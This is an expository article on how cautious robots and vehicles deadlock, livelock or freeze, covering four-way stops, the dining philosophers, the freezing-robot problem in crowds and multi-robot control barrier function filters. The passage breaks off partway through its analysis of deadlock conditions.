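# Deadlock, starvation and freezing among cautious autonomous agents

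## What it means for a group of agents to stop making progress

Autonomous agents such as mobile robots and driverless cars share space with people and with one another, and their designers usually make them hold back when a movement might be unsafe. This prevents collisions, but it can also bring one agent or a whole group to a permanent standstill, even though nothing has broken and every agent has followed its rules. Computer scientists encountered the same problem in the 1960s, when several programs first had to share one machine's memory, disks and printers, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from their work.

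Cars can deadlock at a four-way stop. Suppose four cars, one on each arm of an American crossroads, reach their stop lines at the same moment, and all four drivers mean to go straight on. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, advises that the first to stop goes first and that in a tie the car farthest to the right goes first. California's rule for ties, in section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, covers only two vehicles and requires the driver on the left to yield to the one on the right. With four cars, every driver has somebody on the right, so if they all yield to the right, nobody moves. Maryland's law only tells drivers to whom they must yield, so the Harford County Sheriff's Office, in *Four Way Stops*, answers the question of who has the right of way with "no one".

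### Safety and liveness

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) separated two kinds of property that a program with several simultaneous processes should have. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In the form most people now use, from Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), safety means that something bad never happens and liveness means that something good eventually does. At the crossroads, "no two cars collide" is a safety property and "every car gets across" is a liveness property.

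Alpern and Schneider (1985) give the exact definitions in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of the system as an infinite sequence of states. Here, α is a finite beginning of a run and β is an infinite continuation.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has some beginning α such that αβ violates P for every β. The damage happens at an identifiable point and no later event repairs it.
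- P is a liveness property if every α has some β such that αβ satisfies P. Whatever has happened so far, the good thing may still come.

So an investigator can say when a collision happened but not when liveness failed. However long the four cars have stood there, they might move in the next second, and only someone who knows the rules the drivers follow can say that they never will. But a claim that something happens within a set time is a safety property, as Lamport points out in *Liveness* (2024), because a finite part of the record can refute it. "Every car crosses within two minutes" is therefore a stronger requirement than liveness, and proving liveness does not prove it.

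Lamport also notes that a program trivially keeps two processes from being in the same protected piece of code at once if no process ever enters it. Likewise, four cars that never leave their stop lines satisfy the requirement that no two cars collide, so a proof that a vehicle is safe does not show that it will arrive. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) observe that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known set of rules on distance and yielding for automated cars, does not guarantee progress. Their own protocol keeps cars safe in all traffic, but they could prove liveness only for sparse traffic.

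### Deadlock, livelock, starvation and freezing

Deadlock is a state in which each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none can ever move. The four law-abiding drivers are in one. The meaning of "deadlock freedom" varies, which matters when comparing proofs. Alpern and Schneider class it as a safety property, because a deadlock is a definite bad state. Lamport warns that in work on mutual exclusion the term often means a stronger property, that whenever some process is trying to enter its critical section, some process eventually does. This property also excludes livelock.

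In a livelock, agents keep adjusting to one another but make no progress. Two drivers edge forward, see each other move, brake, pause, and edge forward again. Edsger Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* calls the software equivalent "After you"-"After you" blocking. In his example, each process adds 1 to a shared counter and may proceed only if the result is exactly 1; otherwise it subtracts 1 and tries again. With unlucky timing, each of two processes always adds its 1 before the other has subtracted its own, so the counter swings between 1 and 2 and neither process proceeds. Dijkstra rejected any solution in which this could happen, however improbable the timing.

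In starvation, one agent waits indefinitely while the others keep making progress. The last rule on NHTSA's list, "When in Doubt, Bail Out", overrides the others and tells drivers to let other traffic go ahead whenever they feel uncomfortable. At a junction that is always busy, a nervous enough driver who follows this rule could wait indefinitely.

Freezing needs only one agent, whose planner stops or retreats because it judges every way forward unsafe although a feasible one exists. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which the planner "decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and finds it too narrow because it covers only the extreme case of a robot stopped completely in a very dense crowd. An automated car that creeps across an intersection has a milder form of the same fault. Freezing differs from deadlock in practice because a frozen car may sit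 still while everyone else moves past, and a better planner might free it, whereas in a deadlock each agent may be right that it cannot go.

In scheduling, fairness means that every persistent request is eventually granted. Lamport distinguishes a weak and a strong form. Suppose a car is waiting to cross a busy road where usable gaps repeatedly open and close. Weak fairness guarantees a turn only to an agent whose opportunity stays open until it acts, so the car could wait forever. Strong fairness guarantees a turn to any agent whose opportunity keeps recurring, so a proof of progress that relies on it assumes that the car will eventually cross. According to Owicki and Lamport, safety proofs do not depend on fairness, but many programs are live only if the underlying system is fair.

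In the distributive sense, fairness means that agents share waiting time evenly. A junction that admits one car from the side road every hour is fair to that road in the scheduling sense but grossly unfair in the distributive sense. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seats language models at the table described next and measures distributive fairness with an index based on the Gini coefficient of the meals each one gets. An even split does not by itself show that agents are making progress, because four cars that never move also share the waiting equally.

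### The dining philosophers and the four conditions

According to Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers*, Dijkstra set the best-known puzzle about deadlock in 1965, and Tony Hoare gets the credit for its present form. Five philosophers sit around a table, alternating between thinking and eating. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat the spaghetti. An obvious program for each philosopher is to pick up the left fork, then the right fork, eat, and put both down. This program is safe in that no two neighbours can eat at once. But if all five get hungry together, each takes the left fork, finds the right one gone, and waits for a neighbour who is also waiting.

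Dijkstra's repair lets a hungry philosopher start eating only when neither neighbour is eating, and the philosopher takes both forks in one step. Deadlock cannot occur because nobody holds a single fork while waiting for the other. Starvation is still possible, however. If a philosopher's two neighbours eat in overlapping turns, so that at least one of them is always eating, the philosopher between them never gets both forks. Dijkstra thought this would probably make the solution unacceptable in practice.

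*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) examines what the forks have in common with disks, files and road space. It identifies four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to arise, and uses cars blocking one another around a square as an example.

- **Exclusive use** (mutual exclusion). Only one agent at a time can have the resource. Two cars cannot occupy the same piece of road.
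- **Holding while waiting.** An agent keeps what it has while it waits for more. A car cannot leave the space it is in until it gets the next one.
- **No forced release** (no preemption). Nobody can take a resource away from its holder. Coffman and colleagues assume that no outside agent removes the cars.
- **Circular wait.** There is a closed chain of agents, each holding something that another member of the chain needs.

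Road space fits these conditions more closely than most computer resources do. An operating system can interrupt a program, save its state and give the processor to another program with little overhead. A car always occupies some space, even when its driver isn't trying to go anywhere, and it can give up that space only by moving into another.

### Four cars in a ring

Suppose the four drivers now lose patience and all pull forward at once. We can divide the junction into quarters and name each car after the arm it came from. A car going straight on passes through two quarters, and each car has reached its first.

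| Car | Occupies | Needs next | Occupied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | southeast quarter | northeast quarter | East |
| East | northeast quarter | northwest quarter | North |
| North | northwest quarter | southwest quarter | West |
| West | southwest quarter | southeast quarter | South |

The cars are now in the same position as the dining philosophers, who each hold one fork and wait for another. A wait-for graph can show this situation. Temple University's *CIS 307* course notes define it as a graph in which each process is a node and an arrow runs from one process to another that holds a resource the first one needs.

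```
South ───► East
  ▲          │
  │          ▼
West  ◄─── North
```

When there is one of each resource, this graph contains a loop exactly when there is a deadlock. Coffman and colleagues show that if resources are interchangeable, such as two lanes that would serve equally well, a loop is still necessary for deadlock but no longer sufficient. The drivers who yielded to the right at their stop lines formed the same graph. The resource each driver held was precedence over the car on the left, which the driver could not use until the car on the right had gone.

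Removing any one of the four conditions prevents the loop. Exclusive use is the hardest to remove, since that would take a bridge to give each road its own space. The other three have classical solutions, which Coffman and colleagues credit to J. W. Havender.

With all-or-nothing claims, no car holds one quarter while waiting for another. Each car stays behind its line until both of the quarters it needs are free, then takes them together. South and North use different quarters and can cross at the same time, as can East and West. Some space sits idle because a car reserves its second quarter before reaching it. Starvation also returns, in exactly the form Dijkstra described. East needs one quarter that South uses and one that North uses, so a steady stream of South and North cars whose crossings overlap can keep East waiting forever.

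Under forced release, a car that cannot get its next quarter reverses out of the one it has and asks again for both. One car reversing is enough to open the ring, provided that nobody has pulled up behind it. If all four reverse and then all four pull forward, the deadlock becomes a livelock. Coffman and colleagues recommend forced release only where an agent can easily save and later restore its work. They also describe a version that intervenes only once a deadlock exists. A supervisor works out which tasks could finish with the resources now free, adds the resources those tasks would release, and repeats the calculation. Any tasks that still could not finish are deadlocked, and the supervisor takes resources from those that are least disruptive to interrupt.

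Claiming resources in a fixed order removes the circular wait. Suppose the quarters are numbered 1 (southeast), 2 (northeast), 3 (northwest) and 4 (southwest), and every car must claim its lower-numbered quarter first. South, East and North already do. West drives through 4 and then 1, so it must claim 1 first and wait at the line while South is in that quarter. This leaves quarter 4 empty, so North can drive out through it, followed by East and then South. Dijkstra's *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* gives the general argument: an agent stuck forever waits for a resource whose holder is itself stuck waiting for a higher-numbered one, and this chain cannot continue past the highest number. In this example, West is the car that has to wait only because the numbering starts in the southeast. Dijkstra still called the method ugly because the numbering is arbitrary.

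Avoidance by look-ahead leaves all four conditions in place but refuses requests that could lead to deadlock. Coffman and colleagues call a state "safe" if there is still some order in which every task can finish (the term does not refer to collisions). With South, East and North each in their first quarter, the state is safe because North can leave, then East, then South. West now asks to enter the southwest quarter. The quarter is empty, but the supervisor must refuse because granting the request would complete the circle of waiting cars. To make this decision, the supervisor must know in advance where every car is going. If it knows only the most that each task might need, it will refuse some harmless requests. Even the safe state is poor, since the three cars can leave only one at a time. Coffman and colleagues thought that avoiding such "near deadlock" might matter more in practice than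 avoiding deadlock itself.

Dijkstra's other solution resembles the rule drivers follow at a four-way stop, "first to stop, first to go". A philosopher who becomes hungry draws an arrow to each neighbour who is already hungry or eating, and waits until those arrows have gone. Nobody is waiting for a newcomer, so a newcomer's arrows can never close a loop, and if every meal ends, everyone eventually eats. The proof requires that two neighbours never draw their arrows at the same instant, and Dijkstra concedes that enforcing this is the same kind of problem as the one he set out to solve. Four cars that arrive together break this condition. Something has to distinguish them, and identical agents following the same deterministic rule cannot create that distinction among themselves.

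### Why caution matters

Cautious agents violate the assumptions behind each of these cures because they claim more than they need and sometimes wait when they could go.

Safety margins that may not overlap turn free space into occupied space. They therefore create conflicts, and arrows in the wait-for graph, between agents that were never going to touch. Suppose a delivery robot 0.6 metres wide claims half a metre on either side. It needs 1.6 metres, so it passes easily along a corridor 3 metres wide. Two such robots meeting there need 3.2 metres and cannot pass each other, although their bodies would fill only 1.2 metres and neither margin is unreasonable.

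Cautious agents usually stop when in doubt. In the protocol of Cai and colleagues, every car must always be able to fall back on maximum braking to a complete stop, and the safety proof depends on this. Stopping is a sound way to avoid a crash, but a stopped car still occupies road that other cars may be waiting to use.

"When in Doubt, Bail Out" has a similar effect at a four-way stop. Its advice is good when one driver is uneasy and the other three are confident. If all four are uneasy, each waits for the other three, and the graph has twelve arrows instead of the four produced by yielding to the right. The extra arrows make the standstill harder to clear. When each driver waits only for the car on the right, one who loses patience and goes frees the car on the left, which frees the next, until the junction is empty. But if every driver is waiting for all the others, the other three are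 still stuck after one goes.

Margins can also add up within a single robot. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot in "paralysis", with one module that forbids slightly risky positions, another that penalises detours and a third that discourages accelerating from rest. Each time the robot replans, waiting a moment longer scores slightly better than committing to either of two nearly equal routes, so it waits and replans again. Crowds can also cause freezing. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze because its overly conservative predictions of where nearby people will go, taken together, cover every path it might take. Better prediction would shrink the areas it avoids, but the same paper reports earlier arguments that even perfect knowledge of everyone's path would not end the freezing if the robot's planner ignores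 how people and robots make room for each other.

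## Why a cautious robot freezes in a crowd

Robots have shared floors with the public since the late 1990s, when RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) reports that nearly every such robot before 2010 worked in two stages, first predicting where people would go and then planning a path around them. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how this design fails and called the failure the "freezing robot" problem. The paper counted unnecessary evasive moves as freezing, as well as complete stops.

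### How the planner runs out of paths

Trautman's 2013 Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out the mathematics of such a planner, which repeats four steps as the robot moves.

1. It predicts each person separately. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which starts from a person's measured position and velocity and assumes that the velocity stays constant apart from small random accelerations.
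2. It surrounds each predicted position with a region of uncertainty. If Σ describes the size of the region, A the motion model, W the random accelerations and F their effect on the motion, then the next region is AΣAᵀ + FWFᵀ. Only a new measurement can shrink the region, and the future supplies none, so it keeps growing with every step of the forecast.
3. It rules out paths through the regions, or gives them a very high cost. The cost of a path is its length plus penalties for collisions, averaged over everything the people might do.
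4. It carries out the first step of the cheapest path, measures again and starts over. If no acceptable path exists, the robot stops.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide stands in the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. People 0.5 metres wide come towards it in pairs, one walking 1 metre from the left wall and the other 1 metre from the right. The planner looks 5 seconds ahead and allows for 0.2 metres of sideways drift per second.

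| Seconds ahead | Forbidden zone on each side of a person's centre | Gap left between the pair | Gap left beside each wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 m | 1.5 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 | 0.45 m | 1.1 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 | 0.65 m | 0.7 m | 0.35 m |
| 3 | 0.85 m | 0.3 m | 0.15 m |
| 4 | 1.05 m | none | none |
| 5 | 1.25 m | none | none |

The robot needs a gap of 0.6 metres, and the real gap between the two people is always 1.5 metres. In the forecast, however, the gap is narrower than 0.6 metres when the pair is more than 2.25 seconds away. A single pair only delays the robot, because the forecast gap widens again as they come closer. But if a new pair arrives every 2 seconds, one pair is always between 2.25 and 5 seconds away, so no path is ever clear for the full 5 seconds. Standing still fails the same test, since the forbidden zones also cover the robot's own position. The robot stops only because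 its designers made stopping the fallback.

One way to prevent freezing is to shrink the regions. Some researchers built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others, including Noel Du Toit and Joel Burdick, held the uncertainty at a small constant value, reasoning that the robot would measure everyone again before getting close to them. In the corridor above, capping the drift allowance at 0.2 metres keeps the gap from falling below 1.1 metres, and the robot drives through. According to the 2010 abstract, individual prediction and its uncertainty "have little to do with" freezing, which is too strong for a case like this one. Trautman is more careful in his thesis, claiming that smaller regions prevent freezing only below a certain density of people.

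### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Suppose five people walk abreast down the same corridor, and the planner knows exactly where each will be at every moment. Their bodies take up 2.5 of the 4 metres. The remaining 1.5 metres would easily fit the robot as a single gap, but it is split into six gaps of 0.25 metres each. No path exists, and better sensors or better models of walking would not create one.

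People would usually make room for the robot. The row could open a gap of 0.8 metres, leaving 10 centimetres on either side of the robot, without anyone moving more than 33 centimetres. The planner cannot find this solution because its forecast of each person's movement does not depend on what the robot does.

Trautman's proof generalises the example. When the planner knows everyone's path, the average in step 3 disappears, and the robot must find a way between fixed tracks. Each extra person in the same area leaves less free space, so even the best path gets worse as the crowd grows. Putting the uncertainty back only makes things worse. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces the passage in which the 2010 paper states this as a lower bound. On average, a planner that discovers the future as it goes cannot do better than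 one that knows it from the start, and in a dense crowd even the second planner has no good path.

The proof depends on defining "perfect prediction" as knowing the path each person would take regardless of the robot. A forecast of what people would do if the robot moved forward would include the gap, but the two-stage design doesn't allow for forecasts of interaction.

Video from above a doorway at ETH Zurich shows such an interaction. A group walking shoulder to shoulder approaches one person coming the other way. Before the group notices the person, their projected paths leave no room to pass, but moments later they spread out to let the person through. In a Caltech cafeteria, a robot that didn't expect people to make room swerved so far to avoid a crowd that it hit the wall, although people were passing between one another in the same space. Trautman remarks that if everyone planned as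 that robot did, the whole room would be trying to walk along the wall.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

One way to model the interaction between the robot and the crowd is to predict what people will do given the robot's path, and to assume that they will give way to it. Trautman and Krause rejected this approach because it assumes the robot can control the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. They instead treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted everyone's paths together, including the robot's.

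Their method first predicts the path of each person and of the robot separately. Each prediction is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole paths instead of single positions. A function called the kernel sets how strongly a walker's position at one moment is related to their position at another. Trautman fitted it to recorded tracks, with one part for straight walking, one for gentle curves and one for sensor noise. If a destination is known, the method treats it as a measurement at the end of the path.

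The separate predictions are then multiplied together, along with a term that penalises closeness:

```
p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z)  =  (1/Z) · ψ · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) · … · p(f_n | z_n)

ψ  =  product, over every pair i, j and every future time τ, of
      1 − α · exp( −|f_i(τ) − f_j(τ)|² / 2h² )
```

f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, z stands for the measurements so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The distance h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Trautman set h to the closest distance at which pedestrians pass each other and used values of α between 0.9 and 0.99.

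With α at 0.99, two walkers in the same spot contribute a factor of 0.01, which nearly rules out that combination of paths. The factor rises to about 0.4 at a distance of h, 0.87 at 2h and 0.99 at 3h. The factors multiply over time, so two paths that stay h apart for five time steps also score about 0.01.

The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, then measures again and repeats the calculation. When five people walk abreast, the combination in which they all continue straight and the robot drives into them scores almost zero because of ψ. A combination in which each person shifts a little scores much higher, because the separate predictions make small deviations only slightly improbable. The robot therefore heads for a gap before the people have opened it.

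Finding the best combination is hard because two people who meet head-on can each pass on the left or the right, which gives the distribution several peaks that no single bell curve approximates well. Trautman's program draws many random sets of paths from the separate predictions and weights each set by ψ. A later version, multi-goal interacting Gaussian processes, also accounts for uncertainty about where people are heading. In a cafeteria, someone leaving the pizza counter might go to the soda fountain or the till, and the program estimates from past tracks how often people make each trip and how long it takes.

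### The Caltech dining hall study

On the ETH video, the cooperative planner took a shorter path than a non-cooperative one in all ten trials. But in each trial a real pedestrian had already opened the gap, so the planners only had to anticipate it. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested whether people would make room for a robot by sending one through a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). They attempted about 800 runs over three months and collected 488.

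The robot had to travel 6 metres across a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Signs at the doors warned of a robot and filming, but nobody told the diners how to behave. The first version was a low base carrying a laptop and a camera, and diners hardly noticed it once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The team rebuilt it with roughly the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, to imitate what onboard sensors might provide.

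The team compared five ways of driving the robot. The non-cooperative planner used the same multi-goal predictions of individuals but assumed they would not respond to the robot. The reactive planner, a version of the widely used dynamic window approach, moved only straight ahead, at the fastest speed that looked safe over the next half second. Six people also drove the robot by remote control. On every run, an operator walked within a few metres of the robot. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, the operator pressed an emergency stop and the run counted as unsafe.

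| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal interacting Gaussian processes | 108 | 19% |
| Human remote control | 85 | none, by design |
| Reactive planner | not listed separately | none, by design |

The two planners that ignored cooperation failed in different ways. Above 0.55 people per square metre, the reactive planner froze and waited for the crowd to thin out. The non-cooperative planner kept moving but crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. Its caution about people made it less safe as well as slower. It was unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities of 0.3 and above, and in more than 80% at 0.55 and above.

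Stopping also makes it harder to start again. Trautman and colleagues observed that people could not tell whether a stationary robot was waiting for them or switched off. The cooperative robot turned on the spot when its way was blocked, which showed that it was looking for a way through. (One diner responded by circling with it, always staying in front.)

Overall, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal planner, but part of that gap arose because the multi-goal planner made a larger share of its runs in thin crowds, as the counts for each density band show. If the multi-goal planner had faced the same mix of densities as the non-cooperative planner, with its own rate of unsafe runs in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still half the non-cooperative planner's rate.

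The study also reports that the multi-goal planner performed comparably with human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. That describes its speed better than its safety, since all five of its runs were unsafe at average densities above 0.8, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder. The human operators did better than every planner at all densities, although they too found crowds above 0.8 extremely difficult. The operator accompanying the robot probably affected how the crowd behaved, as the study acknowledges, and diners may have been making room for a person as well as a robot.

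### When people do not yield

A robot that counts on people to make room may hit someone who is looking at a phone, hasn't noticed the robot, or refuses to move.

Trautman replies that the robot's observations override its initial expectation of cooperation. As it approaches someone who keeps walking straight, it increasingly favours a prediction in which that person never yields, and it goes around. This happened in the dining hall, but the robot there needed only half a second to stop from full speed, so it had time to wait for the evidence. A heavier or faster robot has to commit earlier, with less evidence.

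Ignoring cooperation is not safe either, as the runs along the dining hall walls showed. Trautman's 2017 paper argues that a planner which models people and the robot independently will be either too cautious or too aggressive, because it cannot estimate how much cooperation to expect. The paper also acknowledges a weakness in the original method, whose random sampling is guaranteed to find the best combination of paths only with unlimited samples. The number of samples needed to cover the possibilities grows as 2 to the power 2nT, for n people and T time steps, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for five people and ten steps.

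The closeness term is also crude because it applies the same margin to everyone, whether they are strolling or running for a train. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, object that hand-written distance terms capture only simple interactions, and they learn the joint behaviour from data instead. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* goes further and trains the robot's avoidance behaviour by reinforcement learning. Trautman's own revision makes the penalty depend on each person's "flexibility", which it estimates from how firmly that person has kept to one course.

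Trautman and Patel later ran a faster version of the method against 61 recorded walks through crowds. The human walkers kept an average of 0.89 metres from the nearest pedestrian, compared with 0.55 metres for the cooperative planner and 0.4 metres for the dynamic window approach, the standard reactive planner. Recorded pedestrians cannot step aside for a robot, so the test shows what happens when people don't cooperate as the planner expects.

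### Avoiding the trap, checking the plan and following the crowd

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent freezing without relying on cooperation. It describes geometrically how a robot gets stuck. Let Ω be the distance the robot must keep from any obstacle. If a row of stationary people stands within Ω of the robot, and neighbours in the row are less than 2Ω apart, every forward movement violates that distance.

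Frozone tries to predict such a row before it forms. It identifies the people who are heading across the robot's path, predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. The robot then turns by the smallest angle that avoids this shape, and passes behind people where it can. A learned collision-avoidance policy handles the rest of the driving. Frozone reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods and success rates up to 50% higher. It is meant for crowds of at most about 1 person per square metre, and the paper acknowledges that beyond a certain density it is hard to rule out freezing without human cooperation. The method would still fail with five people abreast in a corridor, because the robot would have nowhere to turn.

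The regions of uncertainty have improved too. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sets their size by conformal prediction, which assumes no particular distribution of errors. The program records how wrong its recent forecasts were and adjusts the regions so that, over time, errors exceed them only in a chosen fraction δ of cases. The regions widen after a run of bad forecasts and shrink after a run of good ones. The program makes this adjustment separately for each of 12 steps into the future.

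Honest regions can be large, and a planner that may never enter them freezes just as the one in the corridor did. CoCoNav therefore has its planner draw up a path that makes progress, with a penalty for entering a region but no ban. A separate check then compares the whole path with the regions. If the path fails, the program checks a short list of fallbacks, such as holding position, slowing down or braking into a turn. If these also fail, the robot brakes and the program records that it had no certified action.

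For a run of T steps, Guo and colleagues prove that

```
share of steps with too little clearance  ≤  δ + r_T + share of steps with a missed pedestrian

+ share of steps with no certified action
```

where r_T shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This is a safety result about long-run averages. It does not bound the risk in any single encounter, and it does not promise that the robot will arrive. It is also weakest in the crowds that cause freezing, because those are where steps without a certified action are likely to pile up.

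In simulation, with up to 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. An earlier planner that also used conformal regions, but without the relaxed rule, took 102 seconds on average against an oncoming flow of eight people, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never finished within the time limit. In a separate test with eight people, a near-absolute ban on entering the regions led to a travel time of 47 seconds and an average closest distance of 0.65 metres. Dropping both the ban and the check cut these to 27 seconds and 0.52 metres. CoCoNav, which combines the relaxed rule with the check, took 29 seconds and had an average closest distance of 0.56 metres, so the check added 2 seconds of travel time and 4 centimetres of distance.

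Each configuration had only ten trials, and the crowds were thin. Twelve people in a 10-by-10-metre area is 0.12 per square metre, well below the density at which the Caltech planners performed poorly. CoCoNav's forecasts also ignore the robot's intended path, so the check would fail when people stood in a row, even if they were about to move apart.

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the robot follow people who are already going its way to avoid freezing. A person walking ahead opens a path through the crowd, which the robot can use before it closes. HiCrowd groups nearby people by position, speed and direction. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses a point for the robot to follow. In training, the policy is rewarded for matching the motion of a nearby group and for getting closer to the goal. A conventional short-range planner steers the robot towards the chosen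 point and avoids collisions.

The researchers tested it in simulation on scenes from recorded crowds, once with pedestrians who reacted to the robot and once with pedestrians who followed their recorded paths regardless. Comparing the two runs shows how much each method depends on people making room.

| Method | Success, people react | Success, people do not react | Collisions, people do not react | Time steps at a standstill, people do not react |
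|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Its short-range planner alone | 98% | 76% | 9% | 5.6% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 100% | 55% | 44% | 0.5% |
| ORCA (reactive) | 77% | 61% | 26% | 4.4% |
| SARL (learned) | 78% | 24% | 71% | 1.4% |

Every method avoided collisions when pedestrians reacted to the robot, but had some when they stopped reacting. The worry about robots that rely on people to make way is therefore well founded, even for learned policies that contain no explicit assumption about yielding. CrowdAttn looked as reliable as HiCrowd until the pedestrians ignored it. HiCrowd's performance fell least, but following the crowd did not remove the trade-off between freezing and collisions. Compared with its own short-range planner, HiCrowd nearly eliminated standstills and cut travel time from 41 seconds to 22, but collisions rose from 9% to 12%.

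Zhu and colleagues also ran 20 trials in a busy science museum, often with about ten people around the robot, and observed no collisions or freezing. For safety, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors again saw a person with the robot. The method does not yet handle walls and other fixed obstacles, and the trials took place in a wide open area. The method's advantage is greatest where the crowd moves in clear streams. In the Caltech dining hall, people crossed in every direction between the counters, so a robot would often have had no stream to join.

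## How collision-avoidance controllers block one another

When several robots share a floor, each usually runs a controller that adjusts its movements many times a second to avoid the others. Engineers can prove that some of these controllers prevent every collision, but those proofs do not show that the robots will reach their destinations. Robots that follow such a controller perfectly can still meet, stop and block one another permanently.

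### The control barrier function filter

A control barrier function is a function of the robots' state that is non-negative when they are safe. A filter built on it sits between a robot's navigation program and its motors and changes any command that would make the function negative. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses a standard version of this filter for robots that can move in any direction. Each robot i, with position p_i and goal g_i, repeats the following calculation.

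```
desired velocity      û_i  =  k_i (g_i − p_i)

barrier function      h_ij  =  |p_i − p_j|² − D²

safety condition      dh_ij/dt  ≥  −γ h_ij

robot i's share       (p_i − p_j) · u_i  ≥  −(γ/4) h_ij     for every other robot j

filtered velocity     the u_i that meets all these shares and minimises |u_i − û_i|²
```

The desired velocity points straight at the goal and shrinks as the robot gets closer. D is the smallest distance allowed between the centres of two robots, so h_ij is zero when they are that far apart and negative when they are too close. The safety condition lets h_ij fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and the constant γ sets how quickly the robots may close the distance between them. Neither robot controls the other, so each takes on half of the condition. If both keep to their halves, h_ij never becomes negative. The last line is a quadratic program, a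 small optimisation that changes the desired velocity as little as possible.

While the robots are safe, standing still satisfies all of these conditions, because setting u_i to zero reduces each one to 0 ≥ −(γ/4)h_ij. Grover and colleagues point out that safety is a hard constraint, whereas reaching the goal is only an objective to optimize.

### Two robots meeting head-on

Suppose two robots stand on a line at x = −0.5 metres and x = +0.5 metres, exactly the minimum separation of 1 metre apart. The left robot's goal is at x = +5 metres and the right robot's is at x = −5 metres, so each is in the other's way. Let k be 0.2 per second for both.

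| | Left robot | Right robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 5.5 m | 5.5 m |
| Desired velocity (x, y) | (+1.1, 0) m/s | (−1.1, 0) m/s |
| Barrier function h | 1² − 1² = 0 | 1² − 1² = 0 |
| The robot's share of the condition | x-velocity ≤ 0 | x-velocity ≥ 0 |
| Closest permitted velocity | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both filtered commands are zero. Nothing in the next cycle differs from this one, so the robots never move again.

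Sideways movement would be safe, since the y-velocity appears in neither robot's condition. But the filter selects the permitted velocity with the smallest squared deviation from the desired one. For the left robot, stopping gives a squared deviation of 1.1², or 1.21. Stepping sideways at 0.5 metres per second gives 1.21 + 0.25, or 1.46, because it adds a deviation without reducing the existing one. The sidestep would help a few seconds later, but the filter does not plan that far ahead.

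Robots that start far apart can also reach this state. If the same two robots set off from x = −4 and x = +4 metres, with γ at 1 per second, they drive normally for about 0.3 seconds. The filters start to slow them when they are 6.9 metres apart, and h decays exponentially from then on. Five seconds later they are 1.15 metres apart and moving forward at 7 centimetres per second. After ten seconds they are within about a millimetre of the minimum separation.

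Grover and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two robots and their goals all lie on one line and each goal is beyond the other robot's starting point. *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?*, by the same researchers, shows that giving the robots different values of k, or different distances to their goals, only changes which robot's filter acts first. Neither robot ever gets a command with a sideways component, so they still stop face to face. Three identical robots also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal straight across the centre. The triangle shrinks until its sides equal the minimum separation, and the robots stop there.

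### Deadlock as a balance of forces

To find every state in which robots can get stuck, Grover and colleagues apply the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test of whether a solution to a constrained optimisation is the best one. Setting the filtered velocity to zero in those conditions gives

```
k_i (g_i − p_i)   +   ½ Σ μ_ij (p_i − p_j)   =   0

pull to the goal      push from each robot j that is exactly D away
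```

The number μ_ij measures how strongly robot j holds robot i back. It is never negative, and is zero when the two robots are more than D apart. The equation is the same as for a body at rest under several forces, with μ_ij as the stiffness of a spring between the two robots. In the head-on example, μ is 2.2, so a push of 1.1 to the left cancels a pull of 1.1 to the right.

A robot stuck short of its goal must be blocked by at least one other robot, and only robots at exactly the minimum separation can block it. Every deadlock therefore lies on the boundary of the safe set, where moving any closer would violate the minimum separation. Two stuck robots at this distance block each other, so each such pair forms a two-arrow loop in the wait-for graph.

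- **Two robots** can only deadlock together, at distance D, with both robots and both goals on one line. Such positions have measure zero, meaning that robots placed at random would land on one with probability zero.
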